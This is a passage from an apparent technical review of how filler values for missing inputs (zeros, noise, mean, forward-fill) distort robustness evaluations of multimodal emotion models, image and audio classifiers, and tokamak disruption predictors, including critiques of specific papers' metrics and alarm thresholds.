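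On MELD, where the model chooses one of seven emotions, TFR-Net falls only from 57.0 to 56.5 per cent. This small drop makes a fault in the numerical output for CMU-MOSEI more likely. Anyone with access to the model could check by printing its raw outputs at a missing rate of 0.1. If a few extreme values caused the error of 3.35, limiting outputs to the scale would reduce the error sharply but would not restore the lost accuracy.

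### Does training for missing input protect a model?

Miyoshi and colleagues conclude that models built for complete input are sensitive to the filler, while models built for incomplete input are stable. On CMU-MOSEI, thirteen of the fifteen models fit this pattern. When noise replaces zeros, eight of the nine models built for complete input lose between 2.1 and 12.9 points, and five of the six built for incomplete input lose 1.8 points or less.

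The two exceptions are TFR-Net and MCTN. TFR-Net belongs to the supposedly stable group but has the largest drop in the table. MCTN was trained on complete data, but its accuracy is 82.1 per cent with zeros and 82.2 with noise. MCTN learns by translating one modality into another, and Sun and colleagues note that such models may not need every modality at test time. This would explain why noise in audio and video has no effect on MCTN, but not why noise in the text also makes little difference (82.1 per cent, against 82.0 with zeros).

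The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of its training. The six models built for incomplete input have different architectures from the other nine, and they were also trained on input with gaps. Separating the two effects would have required training the same architecture with and without gaps.

Hazarika and colleagues also tested five sentiment models, including MISA and MulT, with zeros and with noise in 2022, but they added the noise to the inputs instead of replacing the inputs with it. They either set the text vectors of 30 per cent of the test clips to zero or added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to them. They then retrained each model with zeros in 15 per cent of the training data and added noise in another 15 per cent. The table shows how many F1 points MISA and MulT lost on CMU-MOSEI.

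| Model | Text set to zero | Text set to zero, after retraining | Noise added to text | Noise added to text, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISA | 8.45 | 8.26 | 8.36 | 0.19 |
| MulT | 6.60 | 7.03 | 7.95 | None (gained 0.02) |

Retraining almost eliminated the damage from noise without any change to the architecture. MISA and MulT are also among the models that noise-filling harms most in Miyoshi and colleagues' tests, so their weakness there may come more from training than from design. MMIM benefited less, still losing 4.41 points to noise after retraining, down from 9.18.

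The result does not apply directly to noise-filling, because adding noise does not remove the original vector, which a model could still recover. In the zero test, which did remove the text, retraining barely changed the loss for MISA or MulT.

DQF gives more direct evidence on whether training with one filler makes a model depend on it. The gaps in its training data were filled only with zeros. On CMU-MOSEI, its two-class accuracy is 83.8 per cent with either filler. When noise replaces zeros, its seven-class accuracy falls only from 52.9 to 52.6 per cent, and its average error rises from 0.568 to 0.572. CorrKD, also trained only with zero-filled gaps, is just as stable.

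The two-sensor model trained with modality dropout depended on zeros, but it had only one reading from each sensor, while DQF receives a sequence of long vectors. A vector of random numbers may look unlike any encoded word, and comparing it with neighbouring frames can reveal the mismatch. DQF may have learned to favour frames that contain useful evidence, which would work with both zeros and noise. The experiments do not show whether this is the reason.

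### Scattered and consecutive gaps

The pattern of gaps can matter as much as the filler. These are the two-class accuracies for MulT and MISA on CMU-MOSEI, with gaps in all three modalities:

| Model | Scattered, zeros | Scattered, noise | Consecutive, zeros | Consecutive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 77.1 | 70.7 | 83.0 | 80.6 |
| MISA | 81.0 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 70.4 |

MulT does better with consecutive noise than with scattered zeros. Noise lowers its score by 6.4 points when the gaps are scattered and by 2.4 points when they are consecutive. Noise also harms MISA, but whether the gaps are scattered or consecutive makes little difference.

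Scattered gaps break up a sequence more than one long gap does. At a missing rate of 0.5, three neighbouring frames have a one-in-eight chance of all remaining when the gaps are scattered, whereas nearly half of such groups remain intact with one long gap. A model that relies on short phrases or brief movements will therefore perform worse with scattered gaps, whatever the filler.

Comparisons between the tables call for some caution because a few rows may come from different training runs. DMD scores 83.0 per cent with scattered zeros in the audio, but 86.6 or 86.7 in the other three audio settings, which is almost the same as its score on complete input. Either scattered zeros are unusually harmful to DMD, or the team tested a weaker copy of the model in that setting. If the copy was weaker, DMD's reported drop of 2.1 points from zeros to noise is too small.

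### No consistent drop on MELD

On MELD, noise does not consistently lower the scores. LMF has to be left out of the comparison because its figures in the main paper probably come from a failed training run. They show an overall accuracy of 48.1 per cent and a class-balanced accuracy of 14.3 per cent in every setting, even on complete input. A model that always chose the same one of the seven emotions would also have a class-balanced accuracy of one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. In the supplement, LMF reaches 58.8 per cent. Taken at face value, the main paper's figures would mean that replacing zeros with noise improved LMF by 6.2 points.

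When noise replaces zeros in scattered gaps across all three modalities, overall accuracy rises for five of the other fourteen models, falls for six and stays the same for three. The largest fall is 1.5 points. MISA loses 0.3 points here, compared with 12.9 on CMU-MOSEI.

Some of these models had little accuracy to lose. MISA scores only 52.7 per cent on complete MELD data, and always choosing the most common emotion scores 48.1. But MulT had much more to lose, since it scores 61.7 per cent on complete data. Its accuracy is 53.8 per cent with zeros and rises to 55.0 with noise.

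Noise looks worse on class-balanced accuracy, which counts all seven emotions equally. Switching from zeros to noise lowers it for nine of the fourteen models, raises it for three and leaves it unchanged for two. It drops by 1.9 points for MulT while overall accuracy rises by 1.2, and by 3.0 points for MFN while overall accuracy rises by 3.0. This would happen if noise made the models choose the most common emotion more often, since that raises overall accuracy but lowers accuracy on the rarer emotions. The effect is still much smaller than on CMU-MOSEI, and Miyoshi and colleagues conclude that the filler's effect depends on the dataset.

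### The unknown scale of the noise

Miyoshi and colleagues do not report the variance of their noise, so it is hard to say why noise was so harmful on CMU-MOSEI. If the values in a text vector typically vary by 0.1 around zero, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would produce vectors about ten times as long as real ones. If they vary by 10, the same noise would act almost like zeros, as small noise did in the two-sensor example.

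The three modalities' features may also differ in scale, because each set comes from a different encoder. Noise with one fixed variance could be very large relative to the text features and very small relative to the audio features. This could partly explain why noise in text does heavy damage and noise in audio does almost none. Zero-filling independently shows that the models need text much more than audio, but it cannot show how much harm noise scaled to each modality would do.

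The effect of added noise depends on the size of the vectors it is added to, so a published variance is not enough by itself to judge how severe a test is. Hazarika and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1, but they added the noise at different points in different models. Kong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by standardising their features before masking. Noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would then match the typical size of real values, which is one remedy evaluators can use.

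Noise may have hurt the models in two ways that cannot be told apart from these results. It may have replaced a neutral zero, in which case even realistic random values would have made predictions less accurate. Noise of the wrong size can also push a network into a range not covered in training, which may have happened to TFR-Net. DQF, CorrKD and MCTN gave stable results, so the noise is unlikely to have been destructive for every model, but those results do not show how large it was.

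If realistic random values caused the drops, the models would also be at risk from unflagged failures. If the noise was just too large, a system could detect similar faults by checking whether each vector has a normal length, and replace the bad ones with zeros. MISA would then score close to 81.0 per cent, its score with zeros, instead of 68.1 per cent.

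## Image and audio classifiers shown blank or noisy regions

Zeros were the milder filler in most of the emotion tests, but their effect on image classifiers can be severe. A zero-fill test can make a network look much more fragile than the loss of information alone would. Jain and colleagues called this effect missingness bias, a systematic error in a model's predictions caused by the filler rather than by the loss of the information it covers.

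### Black patches on photographs

Jain and colleagues took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and divided each into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each patch 16 pixels wide. They removed patches step by step and tested two networks of similar size. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, received black squares in place of the removed patches, while ViT-S, a vision transformer, received only the tokens for the remaining patches.

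As black squares covered more of each image, ResNet-50's predictions increasingly fell into a few unrelated classes. With half of each image covered, its most frequent predictions included maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's predictions remained spread almost evenly over the classes. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer classified it as a flatworm or sea slug.

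The label "crossword puzzle" fairly describes a picture covered in scattered black squares, which suggests that ResNet-50 was classifying the filler. Another version of the test supports this. It removed the least salient patches first, meaning those with the least apparent influence on a ResNet-50's output. These patches tend to be background, yet ResNet-50 still changed its answers quickly. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the old ones.

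Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. The last of these is noise-fill, so noise and zeros did similar damage here, unlike on CMU-MOSEI. Blurring the patches, which does not fully remove them, reduced the bias without eliminating it. Larger patches did less harm. In a test on 21,634 photographs containing people, blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's labels for the other objects more than dropping the corresponding tokens changed the transformer's.

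Missingness bias also affects methods that explain a model's predictions. LIME, a popular one, hides random parts of a picture many times and fits a simple linear model to find which parts mattered. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the lists of most important patches agreed across colours only slightly more than random lists would.

In the two-sensor example, a zero-fill test alone would overstate how well a model copes with a sensor that fails by giving random readings. With ResNet-50, black squares understate how well the network can use the remaining patches, because the squares add misleading evidence of their own. The low score is still correct if the real failure is a video decoder that paints lost blocks black.

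### The network and the removal method

The main comparison by Jain and colleagues varies both the network and the way image regions are removed. They blacked out the regions for ResNet-50 but dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer. Their appendix also tests a transformer, ViT-S, with blacked-out patches. It did much better than ResNet-50 on all three measures: how evenly the answers were spread, how often they stayed the same, and how closely the changed answers related to the original ones. Much of the transformer's advantage therefore does not depend on token dropping, although dropping the tokens improved the results further. Some of the advantage may come from training, since the two networks had the same simple data augmentation but different training recipes.

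Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the complementary experiment, in which the network stays the same and the removal method changes. They suspected that black squares do harm partly at their borders, where the sudden jump from picture to zero sets off filters that respond to edges. Their method, layer masking, repeats these steps at each layer of a convolutional network:

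1. Erase the hidden region.
2. Fill a narrow band just inside its border with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that there is no sudden jump.
3. Apply the layer's filters.
4. Update the mask, counting a position as visible if any visible value contributed to it.

Near the end, the network averages over all positions. Layer masking rescales this average to count only the visible positions, so the hidden pixels do not affect the output. The band is still a kind of filler, but it blends in with its surroundings.

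The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over removal levels from 0% to 100% of patches. Grey is the average ImageNet colour, so filling with grey is equivalent to mean-fill.

| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

With random removal, the same network scores three times as high under layer masking as under black, although both methods hide the same pixels. In the black and grey columns, removing random patches does more damage than removing the most important ones first, which lost information cannot easily explain. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the most important patches being next to each other, so that removing them leaves one large filled area, while removing random patches leaves many scattered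 squares. Under layer masking, removing the most important patches first does more damage, as expected.

The grid itself causes much of the damage. Randomly removing irregular segments that followed the outlines in the picture gave 0.395 with black and 0.551 with layer masking, a gap of 0.156 compared with 0.396 for the grid. The type of network also matters. Vision transformers remained more robust than ResNet-50 even when ResNet-50 used layer masking.

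A filler can also raise a score. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the main object in each picture with a mask of exactly its shape. Accuracy on classes such as sunglasses and obelisks fell much less with black or grey masks than with layer masking. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, and many obelisks are grey. For other classes, the colour caused errors. With black masks, the network often classified prairie grouse as black grouse, and bee-eaters as kites or vultures. An average over all classes combines scores that are too high with scores that are too low, so readers can learn little about either error from it.

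### Training on masked pictures

A developer can also train the network on inputs with missing regions. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half the patches removed at random, using black squares for ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for the transformer. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its original predictions with far more patches missing, which closed most of the gap with the transformer. Retraining made little difference to the transformer.

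However, the team measured ResNet-50's improvement with the same black squares it had seen in training. The result shows that the network learned to handle black squares, but not how well it would handle grey or noise. The retrained network is also a different model, so its score may not apply to the original. The same objection applies to remove-and-retrain, a test procedure built on this kind of retraining.

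Standard training recipes often cover parts of pictures with grey to improve overall accuracy. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way lost far less accuracy when grey patches replaced parts of the picture. With object-shaped masks, its average accuracy under both black and grey was at least as high as under layer masking, so its tolerance of grey seems to have partly carried over to black. But the network still used the outline of the mask to recognise sunglasses and megaliths, and Balasubramanian and Feizi doubt that more training would easily fix this.

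An evaluator may unknowingly test a network with a filler that was used in its training. Two networks of the same design can get very different scores when missing regions are filled with grey if only one of them was trained on images with grey patches.

### Correcting the outputs

More recent work questions whether the network needs retraining at all. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave it unchanged and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the network's raw class scores z and computes

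corrected scores = Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. With m classes, this takes m² + m numbers, so a network that sorts brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour" needs 20. The team chooses the numbers so that the corrected answer for a masked picture matches the network's own answer for the complete picture. Because the bias depends on how much is hidden, they fit a separate correction for each masking rate, in steps of one sixteenth.

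One measure of missingness bias compares how often a network predicts each class on masked and on complete pictures. If p is a class's share of the predictions on masked pictures and q its share on complete ones, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all classes. Suppose a network with two classes labels 50 per cent of complete scans healthy, but 80 per cent of masked ones. The bias is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

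The results for three sets of medical images, all classified by a vision transformer, are as follows. Lower is better.

| Method | Brain MRI | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, black patches | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Average colour instead of black | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Network ignores hidden patches | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retrained on masked pictures | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
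| MCal | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

MCal removed more than 90 per cent of the measured bias in each case and beat retraining on two of the three datasets. Part of its advantage comes from using a separate correction for each masking rate. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining. Replacing black with the average colour reduced the bias on one dataset and increased it on the other two, so neither colour is the safer default.

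The third row, where the transformer's attention mechanism skips the hidden patches, is the most surprising. Skipping patches should have much the same effect as dropping their tokens, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that a transformer can discard tokens without causing missingness bias. But the measured bias fell only slightly on two of the datasets and rose on the third.

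One possible reason is that a transformer trained on complete pictures has not been trained on so few patches. Another is that the measure counts some reasonable changes in prediction as bias. Masking removes up to fifteen sixteenths of the picture, and when it hides a tumour, "healthy" becomes a more reasonable answer. This cannot fully explain the original network's results, because it still leaned towards "healthy" when the team avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

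Results outside imaging were also mixed. On medical exam questions, a Llama language model had a bias of 0.161 when a placeholder replaced the hidden words and 0.027 when its attention skipped them. For XGBoost on tabular breast cancer data, built-in handling of missing values raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213.

The measure also compares only total class frequencies, so a network that randomly swapped its diagnoses between patients would still get a perfect score of zero. Accuracy is a better test, but the paper is not quite consistent about it. The text reports that MCal improved accuracy at every masking rate, while a caption calls the accuracies with and without MCal comparable. Any real improvement would show that some of the accuracy loss was not caused by the information missing from the hidden patches, because MCal uses only the network's outputs, not the image.

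Like the retrained ResNet-50, MCal was tested with the same filler used to fit it. The results therefore give no evidence that a correction fitted to black patches would work for grey ones.

### Audio clips with everything hidden

Audio classifiers usually work on a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, so an evaluator can mask parts of it much like parts of a picture. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, tested three classifiers on 1,100 clips from AudioSet, a collection of recordings in 527 sound classes. One classifier, AST, is a transformer. The other two are versions of PANNs, a family of convolutional networks, and differ only in whether their training included SpecAugment, which masks parts of the spectrogram.

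The team used three fillers:

- Zeros, which amount to silence.
- The mean, which holds each frequency at its average level in the clip and so produces a steady sound.
- Gaussian noise, with random levels scaled to each frequency's average in the clip.

The noise therefore has a known size relative to the signal, unlike the noise in the emotion tests. But the mean and the noise both preserve the average loudness of each frequency, so neither fully removes the clip. Some trace of the original sound evidently survived even when mean-fill hid everything, because AST's most common prediction still depended on the original sound. It was "Mains hum" for clips of frying food and "Sine wave" for clips of owls.

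The table shows each classifier's most common answer when the filler covered the whole clip, with its average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Filler | AST | PANNs without SpecAugment | PANNs with SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Silence, 0.608 | Silence, 0.327 | Music, 0.187 |
| Mean | Mains hum, 0.691 | Buzzer, 0.216 | Sine wave, 0.512 |
| Gaussian noise | White noise, 0.466 | White noise, 0.342 | Static, 0.229 |

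Most of these answers describe the filler accurately. AudioSet has classes for silence and white noise, so a classifier trained on it learns to give those labels and treats a stretch of zeros as an ordinary sound rather than a sign of failure. An evaluator who expects "Dog" will count "Silence" as an error caused by missing input, although the classifier has correctly identified what it received.

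García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that no filler is neutral, but they define neutral as a confidence of 0.5 in every class, which seems too strict. If only one clip in a hundred contains an owl, a well-calibrated classifier with no evidence should assign an owl a probability of 0.01. The main finding does not depend on this definition, however, because a classifier unaffected by the choice of filler would give the same output for all three.

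### Between hidden and complete

Most tests hide only part of an input. To study the filler's effect in such cases, García-Peguinho and colleagues made 9,600 partial masks for each clip and tracked all 527 outputs. They converted each confidence q to ln(q/(1 − q)) and treated the 527 values for each version of a clip as a point in 527-dimensional space. They then measured how far each point moved from the point for the fully hidden clip, splitting the movement into a part along the straight line to the point for the complete clip and a part perpendicular to that line.

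Suppose a classifier's outputs for "Dog" and "Siren" are (0, 0) when the clip is hidden, (4, 0) when it is complete, and (2, 2) when half of it is masked. The half-masked output has moved 2 units along the line between the first two outputs, which is halfway, and 2 units away from it. The total distance is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, so the off-line share is 2/2.83, or 71 per cent. An explanation method that tracks only "Dog" would show that half the clip gives half the evidence, but not that "Siren" rose as much as "Dog".

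In the experiments, the off-line share averaged between 41 and 53 per cent for AST and between 67 and 77 per cent for the two PANNs networks. These percentages are ratios of distances. The parts off the line and along it combine like the legs of a right triangle, so their percentages do not add up to 100. For example, a share of 77 per cent off the line leaves about 64 per cent along it.

Not all of this sideways movement comes from the filler. In a recording of a dog and a passing car, masking the barks would make the car more prominent, which alone could move the outputs off the line. Comparing the fillers gives better evidence of their role, because the team used identical masks for all three. Any difference between fillers for a given classifier must therefore come from the fillers. Even so, the smallest share, 41 per cent, could consist largely of ordinary responses to the remaining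 sound.

Filling the missing part of a clip with noise sometimes raised AST's output for the correct class above its level for the complete clip. This happened when AST received more than three quarters of the clip. A robustness score based only on that output would make the model appear to improve when it loses input.

### Two networks that differ only in SpecAugment

*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) altered the spectrograms used to train speech recognition networks, to stop the networks from memorising their training data. It stretched or compressed parts of the spectrogram in time, and masked random bands of frequencies and random stretches of time. In one setting, each training example had two masked bands of up to 27 of its 80 frequency channels, and two masked stretches of up to 100 time steps. On the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech,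 the share of wrong words fell from 12.5 to 6.8 per cent. *PANNs* (2019) adopted the technique, also to prevent memorisation, because some AudioSet classes have only a few hundred training clips.

The two PANNs networks give a cleaner comparison than ResNet-50 and the vision transformer because they share a design and training data. García-Peguinho and colleagues measured instability as the standard deviation of the off-line distance across the masks of a clip, averaged over all clips. Under zero-fill, instability was 14.6 for the network trained without SpecAugment and 7.5 for the one trained with it. The off-line distance also shrank sharply when little of the clip remained. Under mean-fill and Gaussian noise, the two networks differed very little.

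SpecAugment taught the network to tolerate blank regions, but not hum or noise in the same places. The tolerance did extend to masks of a new shape, since SpecAugment's masks span the full height or width of the spectrogram and the test masks were rectangular blocks. The network's tolerance seems to depend more on what fills a gap than on where the gap is.

The results on fully silent clips are consistent with this. With SpecAugment, the network's confidence in "Silence" dropped from 0.327 to 0.035, while its confidence in "Music" stayed at 0.19. Music is one of the most common labels in AudioSet, so the network may be defaulting to a frequent label because it no longer associates zeros with silence. AST was also trained with SpecAugment, but it still predicted "Silence" with a confidence of 0.608. The team could not test AST without SpecAugment because AST then overfits badly.

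"Zero" refers to a different value in each of these studies. Park and colleagues masked spectrograms after converting them to a logarithmic scale and shifting their average to zero, so masked regions had the average level. García-Peguinho and colleagues inserted zeros before taking the logarithm, when zero means silence. If the PANNs training followed Park and colleagues' recipe, the network learned to tolerate a different constant from the one used in the test. This would resemble the case of the ResNet-50 whose training with grey patches also helped it with black ones. Training with one flat filler may help a network tolerate other flat fillers, but not fillers that contain sound or texture.

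The comparison covers only one pair of networks, and it measures how far outputs move, so it cannot show which network recognises more sounds when part of a clip is missing. Under noise, SpecAugment also made the main direction of movement off the line less consistent across masking rates. The average similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.61, where 1 means identical.

Among the emotion models, DQF and CorrKD were trained only with zero-filled gaps and were just as accurate with noise. Tolerance learned from one filler can therefore sometimes carry over to a very different one, although the PANNs pair shows that it does not always. A good zero-fill score from a model trained with zeros does not show whether its tolerance carries over to other fillers, and a second test with noise in the same positions would take little extra work.

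## Fusion plasma sensors where zero looks like a real reading

In a fusion experiment, a zero can carry information, as silence did for the audio classifiers. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines very hot plasma with magnetic fields and drives a large electric current through it. If the current suddenly falls to zero during an experiment, or shot, the machine has lost the plasma. This loss, called a disruption, can damage the walls, and a control system needs about 50 to 100 milliseconds of warning to shut down safely.

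Gupta used data from MAST, a British tokamak that ran from 1999 to 2013. The models receive 150 milliseconds of data from 14 diagnostic signals and 4 control signals, and predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds later. An alarm goes off if the predicted current drops far enough. Gupta trained four models on 200 shots and tested them on 50:

- XGBoost, which receives 142 summary statistics instead of the full signals.
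- An LSTM, a network that processes the time steps in order and updates an internal memory at each one.
- A transformer.
- A convolutional network, or CNN.

The benchmark has six failure scenarios: scattered missing values, dead channels, the loss of one type of instrument, the simultaneous loss of related instruments, gaps in time, and a gap at the end of the input window. Gupta tried zero-fill, mean-fill and forward-fill. The error measure is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true current, so always guessing the average current scores 1.0. On complete data, the four models score between 0.47 and 0.53.

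### No current or average current

Gupta does not state how the inputs were scaled, so the physical meaning of a zero is unclear. In *TokaMark* (2026), which introduced the prediction task, the plasma current has a mean of 372 kiloamperes and a standard deviation of 285. A zero inserted before standardising means no current, while a zero inserted afterwards means an ordinary current of 372 kiloamperes. For its own baseline model, one version of *TokaMark* fills the gaps with zeros before standardising, and a later version fills them afterwards.

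Zero-fill and mean-fill are identical in standardised data, but the LSTM scored very differently with each. Gupta's zeros were therefore not average readings, and in the current channel they probably meant "no plasma".

In the tests on single instruments, zero-filling the plasma current raised the LSTM's error by 140 per cent, the transformer's by 89, XGBoost's by 73 and the CNN's by 28. Gupta concludes that this signal is the most important one for every model, although zero-filling the coil currents raised the CNN's error more, by 47 per cent. Gupta also points out that operators can calculate the plasma current from magnetic pickup coils. They did so at the American tokamak Alcator C-Mod when its main current sensor failed, and disruption detection did not suffer. The large errors might mean that the models never learned to use the pickup coils as a backup, but they might also arise because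 a zero gives the models a false current reading that contradicts those coils. The test therefore cannot show how well the models would use the pickup coils if the input marked the current sensor as failed.

The same ambiguity arises in *Tokamak disruption prediction using different machine learning techniques* (2020), which used records from the European tokamak JET that often lacked heating power readings. The researchers set the missing readings to zero, which is also the correct reading when the heating is off.

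A working magnetic coil can read zero. *Deep neural network Grad-Shafranov solver constrained with measured magnetic signals* (2019) describes a network that reconstructs the magnetic field at KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak, from 68 coil signals. There were far too many combinations of broken coils to train the network on all of them. When two coils were missing, replacing their signals with zeros gave worse reconstructions than inferring them from the available data. A later account, *Bayesian neural network for plasma equilibria* (2023), reports that the zero-filled results were too inaccurate for controlling the plasma. Inferred values worked with up to nine missing coils, though accuracy fell noticeably in one of the tests with nine.

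A special token avoids the ambiguity. *FusionMAE* (2025) describes a network for 88 plasma signals that replaces each missing signal with such a token and then reconstructs the signal.

### Half of the readings missing

When Gupta replaced a random half of all values with zeros, the LSTM's error rose by 57 per cent and the transformer's by 85 per cent. With forward-fill, the LSTM's error barely changed and the transformer's fell by 0.4 per cent.

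Forward-fill only repeats readings that survived, so the surviving half contained almost everything the two networks needed, and nearly all the extra error under zero-fill came from the zeros. This is plausible because the time steps are short. Each of the 600 steps in a window lasts a quarter of a millisecond, and with half the values missing at random, the last valid reading before a missing one is on average only two steps, or half a millisecond, old. Some instruments also take readings much less often than this, and Gupta interpolated their signals to get 600 values, many of which are largely redundant.

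Scattered zero-fill is thus a poor test of how a model handles lost information, because so little is lost. It may be a good test of how a model handles a faulty digitiser that outputs zeros between valid readings. Even then, a system that recognised the zeros as faults could avoid almost all the damage by replacing them with the previous valid reading.

### The end of the window missing

The LSTM did worst when the readings stopped before the end of the window. Under zero-fill, its error rose by 212 per cent, to about 1.55, and stayed there however long the gap was. Gupta takes this to mean that the last few time steps are "irreplaceable" for the LSTM, and calls it the most concerning finding in the paper.

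Gupta's own forward-fill results contradict this for short gaps. Forward-fill cut the increase in error from 212 per cent to 1.7 per cent when the last 10 per cent of the window was missing. With the last 20 per cent missing, the increase under forward-fill was 15 per cent. The same readings were missing under both fillers, so losing the last 30 milliseconds accounts for at most 15 of the 212 points. Forward-fill helped less with longer gaps, where the missing readings themselves probably caused more of the damage.

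The LSTM may have treated the zeros as readings taken after the plasma was gone. Given the mean and standard deviation in *TokaMark*, a model that always predicted zero current would score √(1 + (372/285)²), or about 1.64, which is close to the LSTM's 1.55. The comparison is rough because those statistics describe the whole dataset and Gupta tested only 50 shots. A nearly constant prediction would also explain why the length of the gap made no difference. Always predicting the average current would score about 1.0, so a system that detected the failure would do better to ignore the LSTM and predict the average.

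One possible reason is that the LSTM predicts from its memory after the last time step, and even the shortest gap ends the window with 60 steps of zeros. When Gupta instead zero-filled the first 60 per cent of the window, the error did not change. Gupta attributes this to a lack of useful information at the start of a shot, before the plasma is fully formed. However, the gap was at the start of a 150-millisecond window, which can come from any part of a shot. The LSTM also had 240 real time steps after the gap in which to recover.

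When the second half of the window was missing, the LSTM's prediction error was higher with mean-fill (1.88) than with zero-fill (1.55). The alarm results, however, favored mean-fill.

### An alarm rate of 1.00

Gupta's alarm goes off when the predicted current falls below a set fraction of its average for that shot. The table shows the alarm rate, which is the share of disruptions preceded by an alarm, when the last quarter of each window is missing.

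| Model | Complete input | Zero-fill | Mean-fill | Forward-fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| CNN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The LSTM's alarm fails on every shot when missing inputs are filled with zeros and works on every shot when they are filled with the mean. Gupta calls this the paper's most practically significant finding and recommends testing mean-fill for alarms even where it makes predictions less accurate.

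However, all 50 test shots ended in disruptions, so a device that sounded an alarm at the start of every shot would also score 1.00. The score therefore does not show that the LSTM could tell a shot that was about to disrupt from one that was not. Gupta acknowledges that the test set has no normal shots on which to count false alarms, but still describes the LSTM's detection as having recovered.

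There are good reasons to doubt that it could. The LSTM catches 52 per cent of disruptions with complete input, so replacing a quarter of that input with averages almost doubled its score. Forward-fill also raised all three networks' scores above those they achieved with working sensors. Hiding readings cannot add evidence of a coming disruption, so the fillers probably made the alarms go off more easily.

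The results for scattered zeros support this. With half of all values zero-filled, no model's alarm rate fell and some rose, even though the CNN's prediction error tripled. Gupta attributes these alarm rates to false drops in the predicted current, which set off alarms that happened to come before a disruption. A measure that counts only detections counts these alarms as successes.

The alarm rule could also explain why the LSTM scored 0.00 with zeros. Suppose a model predicts 500 kiloamperes for most of a shot and 100 near the end, with an average of 450. If the threshold is 60 per cent of the average, or 270, the predictions near the end set off the alarm. Now suppose that zeros at the end of every window make the model predict about 35 kiloamperes throughout the shot. The threshold drops to 21 and no prediction falls below it, so the alarm never goes off, even though the model predicts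 almost no current. With a fixed threshold, such as 200 kiloamperes, the same predictions would set off the alarm on every shot, and the score would be 1.00.

Gupta also chose each model's threshold on the test shots, trying values from 5 to 60 per cent and keeping the one that caught the most disruptions. Raising the threshold can add alarms but never remove them. Because false alarms carried no penalty, no lower threshold could beat 60 per cent, and if the range had gone up to 100 per cent, almost any model could have approached a perfect score.

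*Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) uses stricter rules. It sets the threshold on separate data, at a level where about 1 per cent of normal shots cause a false alarm, and counts late and duplicate alarms as false too. With complete input, Gupta's alarms came on average only 12 to 15 milliseconds before the disruption, so many would be too late for a system that needs 50 milliseconds of warning.

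*Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) reports missed and false alarms together. It also tests an alarm that goes off only after the warning score has stayed above its threshold for 200 milliseconds. This delay reduces false alarms but can cause the system to miss some disruptions. MAST would need a much shorter delay, but the same idea could filter out alarms caused by a few stray zeros. False alarms can be hard to count, because many of those at JET coincided with real instabilities in the plasma, and the researchers questioned whether they were false.

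Even a test set made up entirely of shots that end in disruption can reveal some false alarms. In *Developing Open Machine Learning Benchmarks for Tokamak Event Prediction from MAST*, Sharma, Jackson and colleagues at the UK Atomic Energy Authority labelled each time step of 417 MAST shots as stable or disruptive. A warning during a stable period counts as an error, even if the shot later ends in a disruption. Their preliminary LSTM had a recall of 0.943 and a precision of 0.838, so about 84 per cent of its warnings were correct. Its AUC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, is hard to reconcile with those figures. But a model that warned at every time step would still have lost precision under this method.

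### Is XGBoost the most robust model?

XGBoost has the highest Robustness Score in Gupta's tests, at 0.841, followed by the LSTM (0.808), the transformer (0.765) and the CNN (0.764). The score covers only the zero-fill tests. Gupta attributes XGBoost's lead to its use of summary statistics, which change only a limited amount when some readings are wrong.

But Gupta tested XGBoost differently. Gupta wrote zeros into the signals for the other three models, but for XGBoost left the signals alone and altered the statistics that a gap was most likely to affect, namely a signal's first value, last value and slope. A real run of zeros would also have changed the signal's mean, median, minimum and spread. Gupta describes the results for time gaps as conservative estimates but still includes them in the ranking.

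One of the statistics for each diagnostic signal is the fraction of its values that are zero. Zero-filling half of a signal would have raised this fraction by up to 0.5. That could have hurt XGBoost, because such a value might be rare in training, or helped it by revealing the failure. The altered statistics test neither possibility. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values, which Gupta also mentions as a strength, would not have applied, because every statistic still has a value after zero-filling.

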